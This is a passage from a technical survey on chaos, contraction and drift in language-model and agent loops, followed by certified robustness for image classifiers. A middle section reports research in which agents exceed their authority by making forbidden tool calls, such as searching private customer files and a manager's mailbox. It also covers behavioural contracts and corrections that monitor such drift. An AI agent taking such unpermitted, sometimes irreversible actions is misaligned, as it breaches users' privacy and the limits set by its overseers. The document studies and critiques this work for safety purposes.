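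In this example the threshold is exact, because the worst case occurs at $x = 0$. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold is far above the temperatures at which chaos occurs. The largest distance between embeddings is 1.21, so $D^2/4$ is 0.367. Jones used power iteration to estimate the Jacobian norms along thousands of steered runs. The largest norms put the threshold at 2,700 or more for every steering strength tested, and at 56,000 or more for one of them. The true thresholds could be higher, because the runs may have missed the most sensitive inputs. In four long series of runs without steering, chaos occurred only at temperatures between 0.63 and 1.9. The smallest estimated threshold is about 1,400 times the highest of these temperatures.

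The proof therefore applies only at temperatures so high that the model is useless. If the logits span a range of 30, the most likely token at $T = 2{,}700$ is only 1.1% more likely than the least likely one, so the loop contracts because it hardly responds to its input.

Low temperatures also suppress chaos, but they rule it out only for runs in which the top token keeps a minimum margin over the others. If that margin is $M$, the factor $\Sigma_p/T$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-M/T}/T$. For $M = 2$, this expression is 0.14 at $T = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ at $T = 0.1$. At a tie, however, the factor grows like $1/T$ as $T$ falls.

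### Stretching over one step and over many

The Lyapunov exponent of a run is at most the average logarithm of the Jacobian's spectral norm along it. Jones found that this bound was positive for every loop in one large set, chaotic or periodic. The median bound was 2.98 per step for the chaotic loops and 2.57 for the periodic ones. The median exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30. A typical chaotic step could stretch some direction about 20-fold, but disturbances grew by only about 35% per step.

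As with the product of layer constants, the direction one step stretches most rarely lines up with the direction the next step stretches most. In one eight-step cycle, no step is a contraction, because each stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21. The cycle is still stable, because the eight steps together shrink every direction.

A better bound multiplies the Jacobians of a block of consecutive steps before taking the norm, so stretching and shrinking within the block can cancel. Jones tested this on 24 loops. For the chaotic loops, the median gap between the bound and the exponent fell from 2.72 per step with single steps to 0.32 with blocks of 8 and 0.036 with a block of 32. The bound had the same sign as the exponent in 13 of the 24 loops with blocks of up to four steps, and in 22 with blocks of 16.

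To compute these norms, we have to run the loop and differentiate the network at the states it visits. We cannot determine those states from the weights alone, so the method cannot predict how a run will behave. The results also change with the prompt. When Jones tried 18 other prompts, the settings that produced chaos overlapped with those of the original prompt by only 1 to 37%.

Even a long measurement may not describe the rest of the run. Of 384 loops that looked chaotic over 300 steps, 65 later settled into a cycle, some only after tens of thousands of steps.

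### Proofs of stable cycles

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain the exact value, so rounding cannot invalidate the result. Jones used it to prove that the steered loop through the full Qwen2.5-0.5B network has an eight-step cycle at a temperature of about 0.77, and that all states close enough to the cycle approach it.

A second proof, at a temperature of about 0.71, established that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle exist under identical settings and that both attract nearby states. The top tokens in the two-step cycle spell "is it", and those in the three-step cycle are a blank line, "The" and "existence". The starting vector alone determines which one the loop produces.

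These proofs also show that the loop is not a contraction at those settings, whatever distance we choose. A contraction would bring any two states of a cycle closer together, but after a full cycle both return to where they started.

States near each cycle move closer together, but bounds over a single round were not enough to prove it. For the two coexisting cycles, the norm bounds failed over one and two rounds but succeeded over four and eight. The proved regions of attraction have radii of only about $10^{-205}$ and $10^{-211}$. The real regions must be far larger, because ordinary computer runs settle on such cycles despite rounding errors around $10^{-16}$. The chaotic loops have no comparable proof and are classified as chaotic only from finite runs.

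### Rounding errors in chaotic and periodic loops

The number of requests processed together, called the batch size, affects how calculations are rounded. To see whether the rounding differences grow, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each from the same start, changing only the batch size. The calculations used 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than those normally used.

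| Result over 1,500 steps | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| The two runs moved more than 1% apart | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Their top tokens differed during the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

When the batch size stayed the same, repeated runs were identical to the last bit. The exponents also predicted the timing well. For example, at an exponent of 0.3, a difference of $10^{-16}$ would reach 1% after about 107 steps. The median ratio of measured to predicted time was 0.91.

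This advantage of periodic loops disappears in BF16, where nearly all pairs separated within one or two steps. A single BF16 rounding error can be a few tenths of a percent. Even when a loop contracts with constant $L$, the total error is only bounded by $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the maximum error added at each step. This bound can exceed 1% when $\varepsilon$ is a few tenths of a percent.

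### Growing contexts

Jones stresses that ordinary generation, where the context keeps growing, is a different system. The context never returns to an earlier state, so the system cannot have a cycle in the strict sense, and the threshold and proofs do not apply to it.

Some experiments came closer to ordinary use by giving Qwen2.5-7B its last 8 or 16 average embeddings instead of only the latest, although the window still had a fixed length. The model was chaotic at more than four fifths of the tested temperatures with the longer window, compared with one third with only the latest embedding.

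Soft Thinking, a published reasoning method, feeds back similar averages but keeps them all in the context. On 256 grade-school math problems, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with this method, compared with 2.3% under greedy decoding. The model solved at most 30% of the problems with Soft Thinking, so many answers were wrong in both runs, and only 6.2% of all answers changed between right and wrong.

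In three stronger reasoning models, nearly all the changed answers came from runs that reached a length limit. When both runs of a problem finished within the limits, changing the batch size altered 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling.

Jones also tested whether chaos predicts mistakes. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts whose average-embedding loop was chaotic. Correcting for problem difficulty reduced the difference to nearly zero. Sensitivity to tiny disturbances is therefore a poor guide to whether a model gets the answer right.

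### Loops that rewrite a text

Other experiments feed a complete text back to the model with the same instruction each time. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two such loops for 50 rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.8. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations."

In the first loop, the model had to make the sentence sound more natural without changing its meaning. On a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgments, consecutive versions scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. In the second loop, the model had to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea. Consecutive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and the text never settled.

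Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt controls which behavior occurs. These labels describe what the text did, and Tacheny makes no claim about Lipschitz constants. The study used only one starting sentence, so it could not test whether the loop brings different texts closer together. A loop that returned every text unchanged would look even more stable than the paraphrasing loop, but its Lipschitz constant would be 1, so it would not be a contraction. A loop can also wander without being expansive. The map $x \mapsto -0.9x$ jumps from one side of zero to the other but is still a contraction, and random sampling can keep a contracting loop moving indefinitely.

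Repeated paraphrasing can also fail to settle on one version. Farid cites experiments by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which it ended in a cycle between two texts, even with random sampling.

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve each of 50 machine learning abstracts ten times in a row while preserving every claim and number. They counted a text as nearly fixed if two consecutive revisions each changed less than 2% of it, measured by edit distance, and changed its word count by less than 3%.

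| Setting | Nearly fixed | Unchanged by at least one revision | Unchanged by the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default temperature | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Temperature zero | 100% | 100% | 92% |

At temperature zero, GPT-5.5 returned each of the 50 abstracts unchanged in at least one revision, yet it changed four of them in the last revision. A deterministic function always returns the same output for the same text, so once it left an abstract unchanged, it would leave it unchanged in every later revision. GPT-5.5 therefore did not behave like a fixed map, even at temperature zero.

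Another model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first revision and last revision of ten abstracts and rated the last revision best every time.

### What a fitted contraction rate shows

At the default temperature, the average change in revision $t$ closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070.$$

Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, interpret this as a contraction disturbed by sampling noise. Suppose each revision multiplies the distance to some ideal text by at most $\rho$ and adds an error of at most $\sigma$. The size of each change is then at most a term proportional to $\rho^t$ plus a constant, $2\sigma/(1-\rho)$. The fitted curve gives $\rho = e^{-0.923} \approx 0.397$ and, if its floor equals this constant, $\sigma \approx 0.0021$.

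They warn that a single sequence of revisions does not show that two different drafts approach each other. For example, suppose a draft has content $m$ and stylistic flaws $s$, and each revision maps $(m, s)$ to $(m,\ 0.4s)$. The changes shrink by a factor of 0.4 each time, which is close to the fitted rate. But two drafts with different content stay equally far apart in content, so the map's Lipschitz constant is 1.

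A good editor should also preserve such differences. Under full contraction, two abstracts with the same title, which the model saw at every revision, would become the same text even if one reported that a method works and the other that it fails.

Wu, Yu and Yin describe a direct test in which several drafts are revised and the distances between them are measured to see whether they shrink at the estimated rate. The test would be most informative if some drafts differed only in wording and others made different claims. The distances should shrink within the first group and persist in the second.

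### Runs that separate at one token

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in ordinary greedy generation with a growing context. They slightly disturbed the prompt embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared the resulting hidden states with those of an undisturbed run.

In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose identical tokens until the disturbance changed one token, and then their hidden states quickly moved far apart. Before that change, the distance between the hidden states could shrink, which gives a negative exponent over that stretch. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference.

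That number depended on how far back the model could attend. If each token attended only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows they separated almost at once. With medium windows they again stayed together. Jaca and colleagues attribute this to the disturbed prompt leaving the window while the generated tokens are still identical. With long windows the runs separated after a delay. An agent usually keeps its prompt in context, so it resembles the long-window case.

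### What a Lyapunov exponent means for text

Jaca and colleagues interpret the sudden separation as a sign of chaos. But greedy generation cannot have a positive Lyapunov exponent, in the strict sense, with respect to the prompt's embeddings. The exponent is defined in the limit of ever smaller disturbances. For any $t$, a small enough disturbance leaves the first $t$ tokens unchanged, unless two logits tie exactly. The disturbance then affects step $t$ only through one evaluation of the network on a longer context. Emadi's attention bound does not depend on context length, so the sensitivity of that evaluation stays below some constant $C$. The disturbance's average exponential growth rate over $t$ steps is therefore at most $(\log C)/t$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows.

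Real disturbances have a finite size and do change tokens, but the delay before they do so doesn't scale as it would in a chaotic system, where it grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$ for a disturbance of size $\delta$. In greedy generation, the runs separate when a margin is smaller than the disturbance. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports 39 of 500 margins below 0.25. If margins near zero are evenly spread at that rate, and the disturbance narrows each one by $\delta$, the chance of a changed token is about $0.31\,\delta$ per step.

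| Disturbance $\delta$ | Delay in a chaotic loop with exponent 0.1 | Average delay in greedy generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 steps | 3,200 tokens |
| 0.000001 | 138 steps | 3.2 million tokens |

This is a rough model, but it shows why more precise arithmetic can help greedy generation much more than it helps a chaotic loop. Measuring how the delay depends on the size of the disturbance would show which law a real language model follows.

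With random sampling, two runs can differ even if the loop isn't sensitive to its starting text, so we have to compare the probability distributions over texts instead. The total variation distance between two distributions never grows from one step to the next, because the Dobrushin coefficient is at most 1. The Lyapunov exponent measured in that distance is therefore never positive, even if the individual texts become very different.

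Some published exponents measure growth across a network's layers rather than during generation. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, call language models chaotic partly on the basis of a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for different layers. Growth across layers ends at the last layer, so this exponent does not directly measure how two runs separate over thousands of tokens.

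For sampled text, the probability of leaving a repeated pattern is often easier to interpret than an exponent. Farid studied loops in which a model keeps writing the same phrase. If $\Delta$ is the smallest margin of any token in the phrase and $m$ is the number of alternatives that trail by exactly that margin, the probability of leaving during one repetition at low temperature is approximately

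$$r \approx m\,e^{-\Delta/T}.$$

With $\Delta = 5$ and $m = 1$, this is 0.7% at $T = 1$ and 0.005% at $T = 0.5$. In twelve GPT-2 loops, the measured temperature dependence matched the margins to within about 12%.

Each repetition also makes the next one more likely, because it adds another copy of the phrase to the context. In GPT-2 the margins grew for several repetitions and then leveled off, so the model could still leave the loop eventually. With a final margin of 5 and one alternative, half of all loops would last at least 100 repetitions at a temperature of about 1.0, and at least 10,000 at about 0.52.

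## Drift in long agent runs and the theorems meant to bound it

In an agent run, tools and other people also write into the context, so the run depends on more than the model's own text. Researchers have measured how soon such runs diverge and how far agents drift from their instructions. Some drift recurs in most runs of the same task, so it need not come from small disturbances. Several papers offer theorems that bound drift, but most assume the contraction they would have to prove.

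### How early runs diverge

Two runs of a coding agent on the same task usually differ almost from the start. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in a simple scaffold and found that the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the model's default temperature of 1 and 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the median was 9 at its default temperature and 32 at zero. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) therefore delayed the first difference by only a few dozen tokens.

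In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the task was to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, and then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

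Most differences in wording matter less. In a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solves an estimated 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% at least once, which leaves 47.1% that it never solves. All five attempts therefore have the same outcome on about 63% of tasks. The same calculation gives 73% for Devstral-2, a larger coding model.

Delaying the first difference between runs doesn't make an agent more reliable, either. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 in the simple scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation of its score across ten repetitions stayed at 1.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

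### Drift that recurs from run to run

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authority even though nobody attacks them. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the permitted limits. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it requires. A drifting agent also searches private customer files and a manager's mailbox. A run counts as drifting if the agent makes any tool call on a list of forbidden ones.

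Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 61%. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden step, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The drift was usually avoidable, since on 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one run across eight models succeeded without a forbidden step.

They also ran each task four times. For the three models that drifted most, tasks with drift in at least one run had drift in about 83 to 86% of their runs. The corresponding figures for the other ten models range from about 44 to 77%. (The lowest possible value is 25%, when only one of the four runs drifts.)

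Claude Sonnet 4.6's drift was concentrated in particular tasks. The model drifted at least once on 66% of tasks, and in 86% of the runs on those tasks. If every task had carried the same 57% risk of drift in each run, the model would have drifted at least once on 97% of tasks, and in 59% of the runs on those tasks.

These runs used random sampling, so their wording almost certainly differed early on, yet some forbidden step usually recurred. For the models that drift most, a stable tendency to gather extra information whenever a task offers the chance explains this better than small random differences that grow over a run. We would expect such differences to cause drift in only some runs of a task. Making these models less sensitive to rounding errors or sampling noise would not remove the tendency.

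### Drift over the length of a session

If errors grow by a constant factor at each step, drift should increase as a session gets longer. *ContextEcho* offers a test of this because it asks its unrelated questions at ten evenly spaced points in each recorded session. A second model rated how well the answers kept to the usual assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. *ContextEcho* measures drift as the difference between this rating and the rating after filler text of the same length.

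Claude Sonnet 5 had already drifted a tenth of the way through the sessions, and the drift then declined slightly. The drift changed by only 0.03 points on average when the scaffold replaced old context with a summary. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, caused similar drift. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the kind of text in the context than on errors gradually building up.

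The size of this drift is uncertain. It averaged 0.165 points in the main judge's ratings but was indistinguishable from zero when two judges' ratings were combined. The questions also mainly measure tone and stated preferences, which may have little to do with whether an agent obeys its instructions. Drift varied widely between models in a September 2026 extension, reaching 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 but staying close to zero for GPT-6.

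Unsuitable filler text can itself produce apparent drift. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied Ada, an agent whose prompt describes its character and values in detail. Tanner filled Ada's context with up to 259,000 tokens and compared the distributions of its answers to three test questions. The distances between these distributions shrank by up to 5%, which Tanner first interpreted as drift caused by a long context.

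But the filler repeated the same bureaucratic text over and over. With varied filler, Tanner found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens and attributed the earlier result to the repetition. (The new test did not reach the full 259,000 tokens.)

### What a stable level of drift shows

*Drift No More?* reports drift that settles at a stable level. At each turn of a conversation, it measures drift as the relative entropy $D_t$ between a model's next-token distributions and GPT-4.1's. In one experiment, three models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user pushed them toward a different style. $D_t$ fluctuated but did not keep growing.

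To describe these fluctuations, the study fits a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t.$$

It interprets a negative slope $b$ as a force that pulls the model back toward the level $-a/b$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a = 29.2$ and $b = -1.43$ give a level of 20.4.

A negative slope can appear without any such force. If $D_t$ takes an independent random value at every turn, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, so the fitted slope is about −1 and the line explains about half of the variance. Llama-3.1-70B had a slope of −1.05, and its line explained 49% of the variance, so these data cannot distinguish a contraction from independent noise.

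For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of the original rules, the slope was $b = -2.44$. Taken literally, this fit describes an unstable process in which the distance from the stable level grows, because each turn multiplies it by $1 + b = -1.44$.

The theoretical bound in the same paper also fails when reminders are strong. It assumes a contraction factor $\lambda$ below one, random disturbances of at most $\varepsilon$ and reminders of average strength $\bar\delta$, and limits the distance from the stable level $D^*$ by

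$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t |D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\varepsilon - \bar\delta}{1 - \lambda}.$$

If reminders are stronger than the disturbances, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the formula requires a negative distance. Reminders helped in a separate test with simulated customers, lowering the average relative entropy by 6 to 12%. In the rewriting task, however, the fitted level for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

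### A bound on errors in tool calls

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the errors an agent makes over a series of tool calls. It scores each response's distortion between 0 and 1, based on missing or wrong facts and on distance from the correct facts in an embedding space. The total distortion after $T$ calls is $D(T)$.

Their proof uses a martingale, a sequence of random values in which the expected next value always equals the current one. Here the sequence consists of the best predictions of $D(T)$, revised after every call. If no revision can exceed a constant $c$, a standard result called Azuma's inequality states that, with probability at least $1 - \eta$,

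$$D(T) - \mathbb{E}[D(T)] \le c\,\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

To bound $c$, Fan and colleagues assume that the effects of a changed response fade. If two runs agree up to some call and then receive different responses, their distortion scores $k$ calls later may differ by at most $\alpha\beta^{k-2}$ for $k \ge 2$, where $\beta$ is below one. (This is the version for a single chain of calls.) The changed response itself can alter its own score by at most 1, so

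$$c = 1 + \alpha(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \cdots) = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $c$ is 4.33. For ten calls and $\eta = 0.05$, the theorem's bound on the total distortion is 33.5 above the expected total, although the total can never exceed 10. The average distortion in the experiments was about 0.5 per call. At that rate, the bound falls below the maximum possible total only after about 450 calls, and the longest experiment had 60.

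The limits plotted in the paper are much tighter because they use a smaller constant than the proof supports. For ten calls, the squares of the largest revisions the proof allows sum to about 116, but the plotted limit uses about 11.

Fan and colleagues also chose $\beta$ themselves, setting it to 0.7 in the program that generated follow-up queries. They then estimated it at 0.68 to 0.71 from the correlations between distortion scores. This agreement doesn't show how quickly errors fade when an agent chooses its own queries. The advice to check an agent against reliable sources every nine steps depends on the same choice, because $0.7^9$ is the first power of 0.7 below 5%.

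The two Django runs differed at token 94, and the effect lasted until the end. If the distortion score reflects whether the final patch succeeded, these runs are a counterexample to the assumption.

The definition of the score already rules out exponential growth of errors, since $T$ scores between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than $T$. Fan and colleagues conclude that their theorem rules it out. An agent whose every response has the maximum distortion also satisfies the theorem, because its total always equals the expected value.

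### Contracts that pull an agent back

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes software that checks an agent's conduct at every action. A contract contains hard rules, such as never disclosing personal data, and soft rules, such as keeping a professional tone. The agent may break a soft rule if a correction follows within a set number of steps. A drift score $D$ between 0 and 1 combines the share of broken rules with changes from the agent's usual mix of actions.

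Bhardwaj models this score with a stochastic differential equation:

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

The agent drifts away from its contract at rate $\alpha$, corrections pull it back at rate $\gamma D$, and $\sigma\,dW$ adds random noise. The equation contracts by construction because the gap between two solutions with the same noise shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$. In the long run, $D$ has mean $\alpha/\gamma$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{2\gamma}$. If $\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.11.

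The main condition in the theorem is $\gamma > \alpha$, meaning that corrections are stronger than the natural drift. The mean score is then below 1, but this excludes almost nothing because the score cannot exceed 1. For the limit to be useful, corrections must be several times as strong as the natural drift.

Bhardwaj describes $\gamma$ as a setting that the designer controls through the frequency of checks and the strength of corrections, but it also depends on how the model responds. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, average drift stayed below 0.27, while the share of successful corrections ranged from 17% to 100% across models. The low drift in these sessions doesn't show that corrections become stronger in proportion to drift, which the equation requires.

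Results from other experiments differ on how well corrections work. On *ContextEcho*, inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all models. Tanner put Ada through ten turns of pressure to agree with the user, which suppressed its characteristic answers. Reinserting the description of its character left its answers as far from normal as before. Tanner had no control condition to show whether a different correction would have worked. If corrections have no effect after some disturbances, $\gamma$ is zero in those cases and the bound no longer applies.

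A second result in the paper concerns the chance of completing a run without a violation that remains uncorrected. Suppose each step complies with probability $q$, and each violation is corrected with probability $r$. For 100 steps with $q = 0.99$, the chance of no violation at all is 37%. With $r = 0.95$, the chance that every violation gets corrected is at least

$$1 - T(1-q)(1-r) = 95\%.$$

Under Bhardwaj's stated independence assumptions, the exact probability with correction is $0.9995^T$, which still decays exponentially, to 61% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. Bhardwaj concludes that correction makes the decay linear, but only the bound is linear. The independence assumptions are also doubtful, since Cao and colleagues found that drift concentrates in particular tasks.

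For a chain of agents, the paper adds up the deviations from each agent and each handoff. Five agents that each contribute 0.02 and four handoffs that each contribute 0.01 give a total of 0.14. This sum implicitly assumes that every agent has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that none amplifies the deviation it receives. If each agent doubled that deviation before adding its own 0.02, the total would be 0.92.

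### Where the constants come from

The table compares these results with the bound in *AOI*.

| Work | Assumption | Resulting limit | Source of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AOI* | each step multiplies old errors by a factor below one | total error stays bounded | assumed |
| *Drift No More?* | each turn brings drift closer to a stable level | drift stays near that level | assumed; the fitted slopes do not establish it |
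| Fan and colleagues | the effect of a changed response fades by a factor $\beta$ per call | total distortion stays within about $\sqrt{T}$ of its mean | set to 0.7, then estimated from the same experiment |
| Bhardwaj | corrections are proportional to drift | mean drift is $\alpha/\gamma$ | a free parameter of the theorem |

A Lipschitz condition can also explicitly restrict the tasks a theorem covers. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, two AI systems argue about the result of a long procedure that relies on human judgments, and a verifier checks only a small part of the procedure. Human answers can vary, so the theorem for this case requires the procedure to have a Lipschitz constant $K$. This means that if the probability of each answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result changes by at most $K\delta$.

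For a procedure that asks $T$ yes-or-no questions, $K$ never needs to exceed $T$, because the chance that any answer changes is at most $T\delta$. $K$ can reach $T$ if a single "no" changes the result. For a majority vote over many evenly balanced questions, $K$ is about $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$, or 80 for 10,000 questions. A small $K$ matters because estimating a probability to within $1/K$ takes on the order of $K^2$ samples. In simple cases like these, we can calculate $K$ from the procedure without analyzing a neural network.

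### What the environment adds

Even a proof that the model contracts would not prove that the agent's whole loop contracts, because the loop also includes the tools. Suppose the model halves differences between its inputs, and the step from its message to the tool's result has Lipschitz constant $L_e = 3$. The bound for a full round of the loop is then $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, which allows differences to grow.

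Many tools have a very large $L_e$. If one misplaced bracket makes a test suite return 5,000 characters of error messages, and distance is the number of changed characters, $L_e$ is at least 5,000. To guarantee contraction, the model would need a constant below 1/5,000. Its next message would then be the same even if the whole error report were replaced, so the agent could not repair its own mistakes.

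The whole-text bound for random sampling avoids part of this problem because it holds no matter how abruptly a test switches from pass to fail. But it requires tools to respond the same way to the same history, so it doesn't cover a changed web page or a different reply from a user.

An attacker who controls such text can make the disturbance as large as the context allows. In Tanner's experiment, ten turns of pressure moved the distribution of Ada's answers by 75% of the greatest possible distance.

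Harmful text can look ordinary. Each task by Cao and colleagues includes tool results with realistic details that make a forbidden next step seem natural without instructing the agent to take it. An agent has to read such results to do its work, so we can't just make it insensitive to them. Access rules outside the model can block the forbidden call without restricting what the agent reads.

Irreversible actions, such as disclosing a private record, limit what later corrections can achieve. In the authorization tests, the most common drift was accessing data beyond the permitted limits. It occurred most often between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run, so a check at the end would come too late. Bhardwaj's contracts therefore apply corrections only to soft rules and count a single violation of a hard rule as a breach.

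### Contraction toward bad conduct

An irreversible action can make an agent contract toward the wrong result. Suppose an agent should never open a manager's mailbox, but at each step it does so with probability $p$ if it hasn't already. The process has two states, "unopened" and "opened", and it never leaves "opened". Its Dobrushin coefficient is $1 - p$, so it is a contraction on probability distributions whenever $p$ is above zero.

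| Chance of opening the mailbox per step | Contraction factor | Runs with an opened mailbox after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |

The worst agent has the strongest contraction, and the safe agent does not contract at all. When an action is irreversible, such as opening the mailbox, a run that starts after the action and one that starts before it can converge only if the second run also takes the action. The safe agent leaves the mailbox unopened, so its two runs stay different forever.

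A stable level of drift also doesn't mean that an agent is behaving well. *Drift No More?* fitted a stable level of about 20 nats (the unit of relative entropy with natural logarithms) for one model, and Tanner objects that such a result is "stably bad". If an agent repeatedly ignores part of its instructions, a stronger pull toward its usual behavior makes it ignore that part more consistently.

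Low drift can also result from doing little. Llama-4-Maverick drifted in 2.9% of the authorization runs but completed only 27% of them. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a scaffold that plans first and then acts, its drift fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs that succeeded and stayed within the limits also fell, from 37% to about 21%.

A safety guarantee for the mailbox would have to show that no step leads from "unopened" to "opened". This condition applies to each run separately, so it can hold even if the runs differ in every other respect.

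## Where certified robustness has succeeded

Certificates work well in several settings that avoid some of the difficulties of agents, most clearly in image classification. A classifier makes one decision about a fixed-size input, and its developers can design the whole network around the certificate.

### Image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer of a network has Lipschitz constant 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. The certified radius for an image is then the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The network already computes the margin when it classifies the image, so certification takes a single forward pass.

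A small Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself, because a network that gives every class nearly the same score has tiny margins. Brau and colleagues describe a common training penalty that enlarges the margins, $\max(0, \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - M)$, where $M$ is the lead of the correct class and $\varepsilon$ is the radius the developers want to certify. For a radius of 0.42, the penalty is zero once the correct class leads by about 0.6.

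Orthogonal matrices avoid the looseness that comes from multiplying layer constants. Such a matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves every length and stretches no direction more than another. *LipNeXt* builds an image classifier from these matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, so it never enlarges the difference between two inputs either.

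An ordinary training step would destroy the orthogonality. *LipNeXt* instead multiplies each matrix $X$ by a small rotation:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ is always orthogonal, but computing it exactly takes too long. For small steps, the method uses $I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$ instead. At an angle of 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million, which could add up to 0.1% over 10,000 steps. The method therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

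The network also needs a way to combine information from different parts of the picture. *LipNeXt* shifts a quarter of its channels (grids with one number per image position) by one position up, down, left or right, instead of using attention. Without these shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The shifts are the same for every image, whereas attention weights positions according to their content. This dependence on content makes attention useful for language but hard to bound.

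Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table shows *LipNeXt*'s results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% at radius 0.14, 43.3% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14, 55.8% at 0.42 |
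| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

These radii describe small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.42 spread equally across them shifts each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. But if an object moves slightly and a thousand values change by 0.1 each, the change has length 3.2, which is outside every radius in the table.

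Larger networks helped most at the large radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, an earlier 86-million-parameter model trained with generated images reached 40.7%, only half a point below the 2-billion-parameter model. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, growing from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. More data helps slowly; Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

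Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference software of a published method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. *LipNeXt* trains with 16-bit numbers, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

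### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without limiting the classifier's own Lipschitz constant. It builds a new classifier from an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every color value.
2. Classify each copy with the existing network.
3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. Use the vote counts to find a lower limit $p_A$ on the top class's true share of votes and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's share, at a chosen level of confidence.
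5. Certify the radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

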